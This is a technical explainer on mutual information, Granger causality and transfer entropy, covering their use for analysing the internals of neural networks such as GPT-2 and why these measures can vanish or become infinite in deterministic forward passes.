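# Granger causality, transfer entropy and mutual information inside neural networks: uses and failure modes

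## What do mutual information, Granger causality and transfer entropy measure?

Mutual information, Granger causality and transfer entropy measure how much knowing one quantity helps predict another. Mutual information comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, Granger causality from 1960s econometrics, and transfer entropy from a 2000 physics paper. All three are observational measures, which analysts compute from recordings of a system without changing anything in it. Neuroscientists have long used them to infer which parts of a brain influence which others. More recently, researchers have applied them to artificial neural networks, where the recordings are the numbers that parts of the network produce as it processes an input.

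A deep neural network is a calculation done in layers. The first layer takes the input, such as the pixel values of an image, each later layer takes the output of the one before it, and the last layer gives the answer. A layer consists of many neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good. After that, the weights stay fixed and only the activations vary. An activation is the number or vector that a component outputs for a given input, and a component is any part of the network that an analyst treats as one unit, such as a single neuron or a whole layer.

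Most language models behind chatbots are transformers, deep networks that process sequences. Software first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. This vector starts the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from the residual stream at those positions, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at the current position. Only attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. The second part is a block of ordinary neurons that acts on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into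 a probability for every possible next token.

### Entropy and mutual information

Shannon's basic quantity is entropy, the average number of bits that an efficient code needs to record the value of a random variable $X$:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits, because its outcome is easier to guess. The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, for someone who knows $Y$. Mutual information is the difference between the two, or how many bits knowing one variable removes, on average, from the uncertainty about another:

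$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The right-hand form is the number of extra bits needed to encode the pair using a code designed as if $X$ and $Y$ were independent. Mutual information is zero exactly when they are independent, so it detects any kind of dependence, unlike an ordinary correlation coefficient. For example, if $X$ takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability and $Y$ is the square of $X$, their correlation is zero, but their mutual information is 0.918 bits, the whole entropy of $Y$.

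Conditional mutual information is the mutual information of two variables when a third, $Z$, is already known:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid Y,Z)$$

Conditional mutual information can be smaller or larger than the unconditional value. If $X$ and $Y$ are both exact copies of a fair coin toss $Z$, they share 1 bit, but they share nothing further once $Z$ is known. For an example where conditioning increases the value, let $X$ and $Z$ be two independent fair coin tosses, and let $Y$ be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Then $X$ alone gives no information about $Y$, so $I(X;Y)=0$, but $X$ determines $Y$ once $Z$ is known, so $I(X;Y \mid Z)=1$ bit. Because conditioning can add dependence as well as remove it, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016), in *Information Flows?*, a critique of transfer entropy, warn against reading the conditional quantity as what $X$ and $Y$ share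 after removing the influence of $Z$. Transfer entropy and related measures have the same ambiguity.

### Granger causality

Mutual information is symmetric, meaning $I(X;Y) = I(Y;X)$, so finding 0.3 bits between two components doesn't show which influences the other, if either does. Analysts usually try to determine the direction by taking time into account. *Granger Causality*, an introduction for neuroscientists by Ding, Chen and Bressler, traces this idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who proposed in the 1950s that one series has a causal influence on another if knowing the first improves prediction of the second. Wiener gave no practical way to test this, but the British economist Clive Granger supplied one in 1969, using linear regression.

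The procedure compares two forecasts of a target series $Y$. The first regression uses only the target's own last $p$ values, and the second adds the last $p$ values of a source series $X$:

$$Y_t = \sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j Y_{t-j} + \varepsilon_t$$

$$Y_t = \sum_{j=1}^{p} a'_j Y_{t-j} + \sum_{j=1}^{p} b_j X_{t-j} + \varepsilon'_t$$

The analyst fits both by least squares and takes the logarithm of the ratio of their error variances:

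$$F_{X\to Y} = \ln\frac{\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon_t)}{\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon'_t)}$$

The first regression is the second with every $b_j$ set to zero, so the second's error variance on the data used for the fit cannot be larger than the first's, and $F$ cannot be negative. If $F$ is zero, adding the source's past does not improve the prediction made from the target's own past. Swapping the two series gives $F_{Y\to X}$, and both values can be positive in a system with feedback.

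Take a source $x$ that is pure noise, with a fresh and independent value of variance 1 at every step, and let the target be

$$y_t = 0.5\,x_{t-1} + e_t$$

where $e_t$ is another independent noise of variance 1. The target's own past is no help in predicting it, since each value of $y$ comes from new noise. The error variance of the first regression is therefore the full variance of $y$, which is $0.5^2 + 1 = 1.25$. The second regression finds the coefficient 0.5 and leaves only $e_t$, with variance 1. So $F_{x\to y} = \ln 1.25 = 0.223$. In the other direction nothing in the past of either series predicts the next value of $x$, and $F_{y\to x}=0$.

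The Granger value of 0.223 measures an improvement in prediction, not the strength of a mechanism. If the noise $e_t$ had variance 4 and the coefficient remained 0.5, raising $x$ by one unit would still raise the next $y$ by half a unit on average, but the Granger value would fall to $\ln(4.25/4) = 0.061$.

Ding and colleagues describe two refinements that matter in systems with many parts. They show that the total linear dependence between two series splits into three terms: $F_{X\to Y}$, $F_{Y\to X}$ and an instantaneous term for what the series share within the same time step. They suggest that the instantaneous term may come from outside the pair, for instance from a common input. They also describe a conditional version, which includes the past of a third series $Z$ in both regressions. If $X$ influences $Y$ only through $Z$, the ordinary measure is positive and the conditional one is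 zero.

### Transfer entropy

Granger's regressions are linear. A physicist who wanted to drop that restriction could simply have computed the mutual information between the past of one series and the present of another, and many did. Thomas Schreiber of the Max Planck Institute for Physics of Complex Systems in Dresden objected that the time lag was an arbitrary repair. Two series with a common history or a common input will show lagged mutual information even where neither passes anything to the other. Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, proposed to ask instead whether the source's past changes the target's transition probabilities, meaning the probabilities of its next value given its recent ones. Write $y^-$ for the last $k$ values of the target before time $t$ and $x^-$ for the last $l$ values of the source. Transfer entropy is then

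$$T_{X\to Y} = \sum p(y_t, y^-, x^-)\,\log_2\frac{p(y_t \mid y^-, x^-)}{p(y_t \mid y^-)}$$

Transfer entropy is the conditional mutual information $I(Y_t; X^- \mid Y^-)$ between the source's past and the target's present, given the target's past. Conditional transfer entropy, also called causation entropy, conditions on the past of other components as well.

A pair of coin series shows how the formula works. Let $X$ be a fair coin tossed anew at every step, and let $Y$ copy each toss one step later, with an error in 10% of cases. To someone who knows only the past of $Y$, the next value of $Y$ is a fair coin, with an entropy of 1 bit. To someone who also knows the last toss of $X$, the only open question is whether the copy went wrong, and that has the entropy of a coin with a 10% chance, 0.469 bits. The transfer entropy from $X$ to $Y$ is $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits. In reverse it is zero,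 because the next toss of $X$ is a fair coin whatever anyone knows about the past of $Y$. Barnett and Bossomaier (2012), in *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio*, analyse a more general version, in which the target copies the source with probability $\theta$ and otherwise tosses a fresh coin. They derive

$$T_{X\to Y} = \tfrac12(1+\theta)\log(1+\theta) + \tfrac12(1-\theta)\log(1-\theta)$$

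A fresh coin flip is wrong half the time, so a 10% error rate corresponds to $\theta = 0.8$. With base-2 logarithms, the formula gives the same 0.531 bits.

Lagged mutual information would have worked just as well in this example, but it fails once the source has some memory. If $X$ repeats its previous value nine times in ten and $Y$ copies $X$ as before, then $Y_{t-1}$ is a noisy copy of $X_{t-2}$, which still resembles $X_t$. The lagged mutual information from $Y$ to $X$ is therefore about 0.2 bits, even though $Y$ has no effect on $X$. The transfer entropy from $Y$ to $X$ is still exactly zero, because the past of $Y$ adds no information about $X_t$ once the previous value of $X$ is known.

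Schreiber's own tests had the same purpose. In one, he simulated a chain of 100 sites in which each site received input only from its neighbour on one side. Transfer entropy against the direction of the coupling was consistent with zero at every coupling strength, while lagged mutual information was often positive in both directions. At one coupling strength, the chain settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. Neighbouring sites then shared one bit of mutual information, but the transfer entropy was zero because no new information was passing between them. He also analysed the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with apnoea. Lagged mutual information was nearly the same in both directions, while transfer entropy was larger from heart rate to breathing over a considerable range of resolutions. He cautioned that both signals could be responding to some external trigger,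 and the same caution applies to most later uses of transfer entropy.

In 1990, the information theorist James Massey introduced directed information, a close relative of transfer entropy. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) writes it as a sum over time steps. Each term is the mutual information between the source's values up to and including the present step and the target's present value, given the target's past.

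### When the two measures agree

Granger causality and transfer entropy both compare a prediction of the target without the source's past to one with it. Granger causality uses the variance of the error and transfer entropy uses the remaining uncertainty. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that if all the series are jointly Gaussian, the difference is a factor of two:

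$$F_{X\to Y} = 2\,T_{X\to Y}$$

The proof uses the fact that the entropy of a Gaussian variable depends only on its variance $\sigma^2$. In nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits), the entropy is $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)$. For jointly Gaussian variables, conditional entropy has the same form, with the error variance of a linear regression in place of $\sigma^2$. Transfer entropy is the difference between two such conditional entropies, so the constant $2\pi e$ cancels, leaving half the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances.

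In the regression example, the uncertainty about the next $y$ is that of a Gaussian with variance 1.25 when $x$ is left out and 1 when it is included. The transfer entropy is $\tfrac12\ln(1.25/1) = 0.112$ nats, or 0.161 bits, which is half the Granger value of 0.223. Barnett and colleagues prove the result for vectors as well as single numbers, and for the conditional versions of both measures.

So for Gaussian data, two linear regressions are enough, and transfer entropy adds nothing. For other data, the two measures can differ. Let the target be $y_t = x_{t-1}^2 + e_t$, with $x$ again Gaussian noise. The best linear coefficient of $y_t$ on $x_{t-1}$ is zero, because $x$ and $-x$ have the same effect on $y$. The Granger value is therefore zero, but the transfer entropy is positive. Deep networks apply a nonlinear function at every layer, so Granger causality could realistically miss dependencies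 in them, which is a fair argument for transfer entropy.

The argument against transfer entropy is that it is much harder to estimate than Granger causality. Granger's measure needs only a handful of regression coefficients. When there is no real effect, its estimate follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, so a standard table shows whether a small positive value is statistically significant. In 2009 Barnett and colleagues knew of no comparable general result for transfer entropy, but Barnett and Bossomaier supplied one in 2012 for a broad class of models. For a target with $a$ possible states, a source with $b$ states and $k$ past values of each, the number of extra probabilities to estimate is $(a-1)\,a^k\,(b^k-1)$. This is 2 for two binary series with one past value each, and nearly 9 million for two ten-state series with three past values each, which is far more than most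 recordings can support.

### Prediction, observation and intervention

Granger claimed less for his test than its name suggests. *Clive Granger* (Hendry and Teräsvirta, 2013), a memoir for the British Academy, distinguishes his definition of causality from his test for it. The definition compares the distribution of future values given everything known with the distribution given everything except the history of the supposed cause. *Relating Granger causality to directed information theory for networks of stochastic processes* (2009) reports that by "everything" Granger meant "all the information available in the universe". Nobody has that, so he suggested a practical test, which is to drop a series from a forecasting model and see whether the forecasts get worse. He held that a cause comes before its effect and contains information about it that no other variable does. According to *The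 relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012), he also held that any finding of causality is relative to the knowledge available.

The last condition matters because, as Hendry and Teräsvirta point out, adding variables to an analysis can reverse its conclusions about which series Granger-causes which. They also report that Granger was disappointed by how economists used his idea. He had meant them to forecast data that had not been used to fit the model, but most tested their models on the same data they had fitted them to. In his 2003 Nobel lecture, he remarked that many ridiculous papers had appeared.

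*One Thing Leads to Another* (2026), a review of methods for finding causes in time series, calls Granger's principle "predictive causality". It concludes that statistical information alone cannot establish a system's causal structure, though predictive causality does imply that structure under certain added assumptions. In practice, the hardest assumption to defend is usually that no unrecorded source drives both series. Barnett and colleagues had already written in 2009 that an experimenter can identify a system's physical causal structure unambiguously only by perturbing the system and observing the consequences.

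Perturbing a system in this way is an intervention. In a neural network, the analyst sets an activation or weight to a chosen value, runs the rest of the calculation and observes what changes downstream. Setting the value to zero or an average removes the component's contribution (ablation). The analyst can also replace an activation with one recorded on another input (activation patching).

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes observing from intervening by writing $P(Y \mid X)$ for the probability of $Y$ among cases where $X$ is observed to have some value, and $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X))$ for the probability of $Y$ after someone sets $X$ to that value. In the first coin example, where $X$ has no memory, an observer who sees $Y_t = 1$ can conclude that the previous toss, $X_{t-1}$, was 1 with 90% probability. An experimenter who sets $Y_t$ to 1 learns nothing about that toss, so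 the probability stays at 50%. In the forward direction, the probability that $Y_t = 1$ is 90% whether the experimenter observes $X_{t-1} = 1$ or sets it to 1, because nothing else drives both series in this example.

Bai summarises Pearl's position as a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention, and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Data from a lower rung cannot answer a question on a higher one without additional causal assumptions. Bai places Granger causality on the lowest rung, which is consistent with its formulas, since they contain only observational probabilities. The same holds for mutual information and transfer entropy when an analyst computes them from recordings. However, a trained network's wiring is fully known, which justifies one causal assumption, that a later layer cannot influence an earlier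 one within a single pass.

### Why measure a network that one can alter?

Researchers can rerun a trained network with any activation set to any value, as often as their computing budget allows, whereas an economist cannot rerun a recession with a different interest rate. Using purely observational measures on a network therefore needs a justification, and the usual one is that they take less computation than interventions.

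GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and a common test case in research, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. In 9,504 pairs of heads, one head is in an earlier layer than the other and so might influence it within the same forward pass. The model also has 36,864 neurons, 3,072 per layer, which form about 623 million such pairs, and larger models have many times more.

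To study 1,000 prompts with recordings, an analyst runs the model 1,000 times and computes the statistics of every pair of components from the stored activations. Interventions need new runs for each component. Removing one component shows its total effect on everything downstream at once, so 1,000 prompts require 144,000 runs to cover every head and about 37 million to cover every neuron. The obvious way to isolate the direct effect of one neuron on another, with all other routes between them held fixed, takes a separate run for each pair on each prompt, or more than 600 billion runs in all. The number of runs is therefore a strong reason to prefer observation for neurons, but a weak one for attention heads in a small model, since a university laboratory can easily manage 144,000 short runs. Observational measures might at least shortlist the pairs that deserve an intervention, provided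 that their estimates are reliable on the samples available and that high values tend to mark real influences.

The other reason is historical. Neuroscientists can record from many places in a brain at once but can stimulate or silence only a few, and in human subjects they can rarely do even that, so they developed statistics for recordings. Ding and colleagues, for example, applied Granger causality to electrical potentials recorded from the cortex of monkeys performing a visual and motor task. Neuroscientists also distinguish functional connectivity from effective connectivity. According to *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, functional connectivity is statistical dependence between two neural systems, and effective connectivity is the influence that one exerts over the other. *On the virtues and limitations of Granger-causal brain connectivity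 estimate* describes Granger causality as one of the most popular methods for estimating functional connectivity.

When researchers turned to artificial networks, these methods already had software and an established vocabulary. The methods assume a signal that unfolds over time and is partly random, such as the voltage at an electrode. The activations of a trained network on a fixed input may have neither property.

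## What stands in for time and for chance inside a network?

A forward pass takes one input through all the layers of a trained network. The same input produces the same activations every time, apart from small rounding differences between computers. To use Granger causality or transfer entropy, an analyst therefore has to choose what stands in for time and for chance, and the meaning of the result depends on both choices.

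### Five candidates for time

| Time axis | "Past" of a component | What can carry influence from past to present |
|---|---|---|
| Layer depth | Activations in earlier layers on the same input | The ordinary calculation, layer by layer |
| Token position | Its own activations at earlier tokens of the text | Attention heads in later layers |
| Generation step | Its activations when the model produced earlier tokens | Attention heads, and the chosen tokens themselves |
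| Order of inputs | Its activations on the inputs shown before | Nothing |
| Training step | Its activations under earlier weights | Weight updates |

Layer depth runs in one direction, as time does, because a later layer cannot influence an earlier one within a pass. But the series is short, with 12 steps in GPT-2 small, and each step applies different weights. An economist can treat forty quarters as forty examples of one process, whereas here the analyst needs many inputs and a separate estimate for each pair of layers. It is also unclear what the target's own past would be, since a neuron in layer 5 has no counterpart in layer 4. The residual stream does exist at every layer, and *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and Xu, 2025) treats it as a series across layers.

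Treating token position as time gives long series with the same weights at every step and a value for each component at every position, so software written for brain recordings will run on them unchanged. However, an attention head reads the output of the preceding layers at earlier positions. A neuron in layer 5 at one token can therefore influence layer 6 and above at later tokens, but never another neuron in layer 5. Positive transfer entropy across tokens between two neurons in the same layer must have some other cause, such as the structure of the text.

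When a model generates text, each chosen token goes back in as input. The last layer helps determine that token and the first layer then processes it, so late layers can influence early ones one step later. Bai applies Granger's definition with these generation steps as time. The available information is the model's parameters, the prompt and the tokens generated so far. The prompt Granger-causes the next token if leaving it out changes that token's probabilities. Any prompt that matters to the answer passes this test, so we learn little from it about the network's internal parts. Work on synergy between attention heads also uses generation steps as time, but takes the heads' activations as the series.

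The order of inputs is the weakest candidate for time. An image classifier keeps nothing from one picture to the next, so if the pictures arrive in random order, past activations are independent of present ones and every transfer entropy is exactly zero. Transfer entropy can be positive when the inputs are successive frames of a video, but only because the frames resemble each other.

If training steps stand in for time, the question becomes how the network forms. Influence can then run from later layers to earlier ones, because the training algorithm passes errors back from the output to calculate each layer's weight changes. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviews a disputed group of studies that track each layer's estimated mutual information with the input and with the correct answer during training.

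### Where the randomness comes from

A language model usually draws its next token at random from the probabilities it has calculated, and some training methods add noise to the activations. Without sampling or added noise, the only randomness is in which input the network receives. A probability such as $p(x,y)$ is then the share of inputs on which two activations take the values $x$ and $y$.

The mutual information between two components depends on both the network and the set of inputs. Suppose a neuron is active on French text and silent on English. On an equal mixture of the two, its on-off state has an entropy of 1 bit. On English text alone, its entropy is zero, and so is its mutual information with every other component. The weights are the same in both cases, and switching the neuron on during an English sentence might still change the output.

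### Why transfer entropy can vanish

Let $S$ be the complete earlier state from which the network calculates a target $Y$, so that $Y = f(S)$. Someone who knows $S$ has no uncertainty left about $Y$. For any source $X$ at all,

$$I(Y;X \mid S) = H(Y \mid S) - H(Y \mid X, S) = 0 - 0 = 0$$

The same holds for continuous activations, since a quantity with only one possible value is independent of everything else.

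If the target is the residual stream at all token positions after layer 6, and its past is the stream after layer 5, then layer 6 computes the target from its past alone. The transfer entropy into the target is therefore zero from every earlier layer, from the input text, and even from layer 6's attention heads, which write to it. It is zero however the network is wired, and whether those heads write large vectors, small ones or none.

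The target's own history can have the same effect in a much smaller system. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) discusses two series that each copy the other's last value exactly. Then $Y_t = X_{t-1} = Y_{t-2}$, so the past of $Y$ already predicts $Y$ perfectly and the transfer entropy is zero in both directions. Yet changing a value of $X$ would always change the next value of $Y$. Janzing and colleagues argue that the strength of this single connection should be 1 bit, and add that directed information fails in the same way because it also conditions on the target's past.

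*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) shows transfer entropy failing gradually as a coupling becomes deterministic. In an example of this type, a two-state source repeats its previous value with some probability, and a target copies the source's previous value with the same probability. When that probability is 90%, the transfer entropy with one past value of each series is 0.33 bits, and the mutual information between the source's last value and the target's present one is 0.53 bits. At 99% the figures are 0.11 and 0.92 bits, and at 99.9% they are 0.02 and 0.99 bits. Transfer entropy falls over this range even though the source's influence strengthens, because the target's own last value reveals more about the source and leaves less for the source's past to add.

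### Leaving one source out

An analyst can avoid the automatic zero by conditioning on everything that feeds the target except the source in question. *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008) defines this quantity as complete transfer entropy and applies it to cellular automata, grids of cells that update by a fixed rule and are as deterministic as a forward pass. Call the components that directly feed $Y$ its parents, and let $Z$ stand for all of them except $X$. For discrete activations,

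$$I(Y;X \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid X, Z) = H(Y \mid Z)$$

The last term is zero because $X$ and $Z$ together determine $Y$. The remaining term is the uncertainty about $Y$ given all its other parents, $Z$, and it measures how irreplaceable $X$ is on the inputs in use.

Suppose that $Y$ takes the majority value of three independent fair coins, $X$ and two others, which together form $Z$. $X$ decides $Y$ only when the other two coins disagree, which happens half the time, so the conditional mutual information $I(X;Y \mid Z)$ is 0.5 bits. If one of the other coins is replaced with an exact copy of $X$, the two always outvote the remaining coin, so $Y$ equals $X$ and their mutual information is 1 bit. But the copy also determines $Y$, so $H(Y \mid Z)$ falls to zero, and the conditional mutual information falls to zero with it. Intervening to flip $X$ alone still changes $Y$ in half of all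 cases, because $X$ and its copy then cancel out and the remaining coin decides.

So a zero here means that $X$ is replaceable, but $X$ can still have a strong effect. Janzing and colleagues therefore require any measure of causal strength to be at least as large as the conditional mutual information given the other parents, and they explain why it should sometimes be larger.

Conditioning on a neuron's other inputs is also difficult in practice. A neuron in GPT-2 small reads a vector of 768 numbers from the residual stream. If the analyst conditions on 767 of them at full precision, the same combination of values almost never occurs twice, so an estimate based on counting cases will be zero for every source.

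### Are transformer layers nearly Markov?

A series is Markov if its present state makes its earlier states useless for predicting the next one. Zhang and colleagues assume that transformers come close to this in depth. Writing $h^{(\ell)}$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, averaged over all tokens of a text, they assume that

$$I\big(h^{(\ell)};h^{(\ell+2)} \mid h^{(\ell+1)}\big) \le \varepsilon_\ell$$

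where the average $\varepsilon_\ell$ is tiny compared with the information that $h^{(0)}$ carries about the text.

The strength of this assumption depends on what the state includes. If the state covered every token position, the assumption would be trivially true. The left-hand side would be exactly zero in any transformer, even one with random weights, because each layer computes its result from the previous state alone. The assumption may fail when the state is the vector at a single position. Attention heads bring in material from other positions, so that vector does not contain all the inputs the next layer will use, and an earlier vector at the same position might hold more information about them. An average over tokens also leaves out the individual vectors that attention needs.

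In principle, a theorem about language models removes most of this difference. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in a standard transformer with smooth activation functions, any two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. Exceptions require parameter values that have zero probability of arising from random initialisation followed by any finite number of training steps. Across billions of comparisons in six language models, they found no two prompts with the same vector. They also checked each layer of GPT-2 and Gemma-3 models, where even the closest pairs were much farther apart than $10^{-6}$, the threshold below which they counted two vectors as the same.

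If the vector at one position identifies the whole text up to that token, it also determines the vector that the next layer produces there, so the conditional mutual information is zero for a single position too. The theorem does not cover averages, but Zhang and colleagues used 3,631 paragraphs, and as long as no two have the same average, the exact conditional mutual information on the recorded data is again zero.

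This says little about how a real layer works, because mutual information includes everything that unlimited computation could extract. Nikolaou and colleagues can reconstruct a text from its vectors at all positions by trying candidate tokens one after another, but they leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. Nothing suggests that the next layer does any such decoding. The proof also treats activations as exact real numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which extends the proof to a model's output probabilities, notes that actual parameters and activations have finite precision.

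Zhang and colleagues tested a residual based on centered kernel alignment, which compares how two sets of activations arrange the same inputs in space. The residual was between 0.002 and 0.025 in eight Llama and Qwen models. This supports the view that neighbouring layers have similar geometry, but the residual does not measure conditional information in bits.

### Infinite information

Mutual information has the opposite problem to transfer entropy, because it tends to be infinite when one quantity determines another. An activation recorded to 10 binary digits can carry at most 10 bits about the input, and each extra digit raises that limit by one bit. An exact real number has infinitely many digits, so it has no such limit.

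Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, prove this for whole layers. The input must have a continuous part to its distribution, with a density that is itself continuous on some bounded region. The activation function must either have a positive slope everywhere, as the S-shaped sigmoid and tanh functions do, or stretch and shrink distances only within fixed limits, as leaky ReLU does (it multiplies negative values by a small constant). Then for almost every choice of weights, the mutual information between the input $X$ and a layer $L$ is

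$$I(X;L) = \infty$$

The theorem does not always apply to ordinary ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. ReLU can send a whole range of inputs to exactly the same output, and for some weights this leaves only finitely many outputs, so the mutual information is finite.

With finitely many possible inputs, mutual information is finite but hardly more useful. $I(X;L)$ then equals the entropy of the layer, and it changes only when the network starts or stops mapping two inputs to the same point. Most networks map every input to a different point. For a test set of 10,000 different, equally likely images, every layer of such a network carries $\log_2 10{,}000 = 13.3$ bits about the input, both before and after training. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the quantity vacuous for almost all network parameters. Information about the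 correct label is also finite, since it cannot exceed the label's entropy, but it too stays constant as long as the layer keeps every image distinct.

Amjad and Geiger conclude that an estimate of $I(X;L)$ computed from samples reflects the estimator and the dataset more than the true value. This applies when one variable determines the other. Two neurons in the same layer usually do not determine each other, so their mutual information is usually finite even for continuous inputs. The rest of the input, which neither neuron captures, acts as noise. Pairwise measures therefore remain usable, but this "noise" can include sources that drive both neurons.

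Some researchers avoid infinite mutual information by building networks with discrete activations. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained 375 networks in which the neurons of interest output only 0 or 1. The mutual information is then finite and well defined, but estimating it takes a lot of data. With 1,000 samples of independent random bits, the simple counting estimate began to fall below the true entropy at about seven bits and levelled off at $\log_2 1{,}000$, or about 10 bits, however large the true entropy was. With 10,000 samples, they put the limit at about ten neurons.

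### Adding noise

The most direct remedy is to add random noise to the recorded activations. If $L$ is a Gaussian activation with variance 1 that the input fully determines, and $\varepsilon$ is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$I(X;L+\varepsilon) = \tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.1$ gives 3.33 bits, and $\sigma = 0.01$ gives 6.64 bits. Each further tenfold reduction adds 3.32 bits, without limit. The network stays the same, so these differences come entirely from the analyst's choice of $\sigma$.

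The scale of the activations matters just as much. In a ReLU network, doubling a layer's incoming weights and biases and halving its outgoing weights leaves every network output unchanged, but at $\sigma = 0.1$ it raises the measured information for the activation above from 3.33 to 4.32 bits. Geiger describes such estimates as essentially geometric. They depend on how far apart the network places different inputs relative to $\sigma$, which has the same role as the bin width in binning.

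Changing $\sigma$ can change which component carries more information, as well as the absolute numbers. At $\sigma = 0.1$, a group of ten independent Gaussian neurons, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, carries 1.61 bits, less than half as much as the single activation above. At $\sigma = 0.01$, the group carries 23.5 bits, over three times as much as the single activation.

Measurement noise can also create apparent links. Suppose that $A$ passes its value unchanged to $B$, which passes it unchanged to $C$. Since $A$ reaches $C$ only through $B$, $A$ gives no further information about $C$ once the exact value of $B$ is known. But if all three are recorded with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1, again for a Gaussian value of variance 1, the noisy record of $A$ helps correct the noisy record of $B$, and the conditional mutual information between $A$ and $C$ becomes 0.205 bits.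 Reducing the noise does not remove this link, since the value rises slightly, to 0.208 bits, as the noise approaches zero.

The false link disappears if the noise enters the running calculation, so that $C$ receives the noisy version of $B$. That version again contains everything that $C$ gets from $A$. Amjad and Geiger recommend networks of this kind, in which each layer passes a noisy activation to the next, because the mutual information is then finite and describes the network as it runs. However, adding noise to a network trained without it produces a different network. Zhang and colleagues injected noise of the same nominal size into the early layers of their eight models, and the resulting per-layer change in the generated text differed between model families by a factor of up to 493, so no single noise level is neutral for every network.

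### A parallel from ecology

Researchers studying chaotic systems ran into the problem of determinism well before anyone applied these measures to language models. *Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems* (Sugihara, May and colleagues, 2012) traces the problem to separability, the condition that dropping a suspected cause from the forecast also removes the information about it. Granger's test works only if this condition holds, but in a deterministic system the target's own past may already contain that information.

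Their example is a pair of populations that affect each other:

$$X_{t+1} = X_t\,(3.8 - 3.8X_t - 0.02Y_t)$$

$$Y_{t+1} = Y_t\,(3.5 - 3.5Y_t - 0.1X_t)$$

Solving the second equation for $X$ one step earlier gives

$$X_{t-1} = 10\left(3.5 - 3.5Y_{t-1} - \frac{Y_t}{Y_{t-1}}\right)$$

Two values of $Y$ thus determine $X_{t-1}$, the first equation then gives $X_t$, and the second gives $Y_{t+1}$. The history of $Y$ therefore predicts $Y$ perfectly, and adding $X$ cannot improve the prediction, even though $X$ appears in the equation for $Y$. More generally, Takens' theorem shows that enough past values of one variable can usually reconstruct the state of an entire deterministic system.

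Granger tests on such data give erratic results. The *Supplementary Materials for Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems* (2012) report that with 300 time steps, the usual regression test detected only the influence of $X$ on $Y$. With 3,000 steps it detected both influences, but it used 23 past values of each series where the true equations use one. On fishery records from California, the test indicated that sardines influence sea temperature.

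Sugihara and colleagues based a method, convergent cross mapping, on this difficulty. If $X$ drives $Y$, the history of $Y$ should contain traces of $X$, so the analyst tries to recover the cause from the effect. For each moment, the procedure takes the last $E$ values of $Y$ and finds the $E+1$ moments at which the recent history of $Y$ was most similar. It then averages the values of $X$ at those moments, giving the closest matches the most weight, and compares the average with the true $X$. The estimates should improve as the record grows longer, because closer matches become available. This improvement is the "convergence" in the name, and it distinguishes a driver from a mere correlate. In the Californian data, the method recovered sea temperature from the histories of both sardines and anchovies, but it could not recover either fish from the other or from the temperature.

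Cross mapping fails when the driver is too strong. The target then loses its own dynamics and follows the driver, a state known as synchrony. Each series can now be used to estimate the other, so a one-way influence looks mutual. Sugihara and colleagues acknowledged this. *Inferring causality from noisy time series data* (2016) confirmed it in simulations and also found wrong directions in some cases of weak to moderate coupling. *A Framework for Causal Discovery in non-intervenable systems* (van Leeuwen, DeCaria and colleagues, 2021) reports that cross mapping also works poorly on strongly random systems, and that it examines only pairs of variables, so it cannot show how several causes act together.

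A forward pass is close to the worst case for cross mapping. Each layer's state completely determines the next, which is the strongest possible forcing. If the layers also keep all inputs distinct, the earlier state can be recovered from the later one, so recovery works in both directions whatever the layers compute. Cross mapping also needs a long record of a system that keeps returning to similar states, which a pass through a few dozen layers does not provide. A recurrent network, which feeds its state back into itself at every step, is a more plausible subject, provided that its inputs do not completely determine that state.

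## What have transfer entropy and Granger studies of trained networks reported?

Few researchers have computed transfer entropy between the parts of a trained network, and most of those wanted to improve training rather than learn how the network works. Some report higher accuracy or faster learning. These gains are weak evidence that transfer entropy measured real influences, because many changes to a training procedure help for unrelated reasons.

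### Networks as estimators

Most papers that combine Granger causality with neural networks use the network to test for Granger causality between time series from outside it, such as scalp electrode recordings. The network replaces Granger's linear regressions so that the test can detect nonlinear dependence. The best-known method, Neural Granger Causality, trains a separate network to forecast each series from the past of all of them. A penalty during training pushes the input weights towards zero, and the series that keep nonzero weights count as Granger causes of the forecast series.

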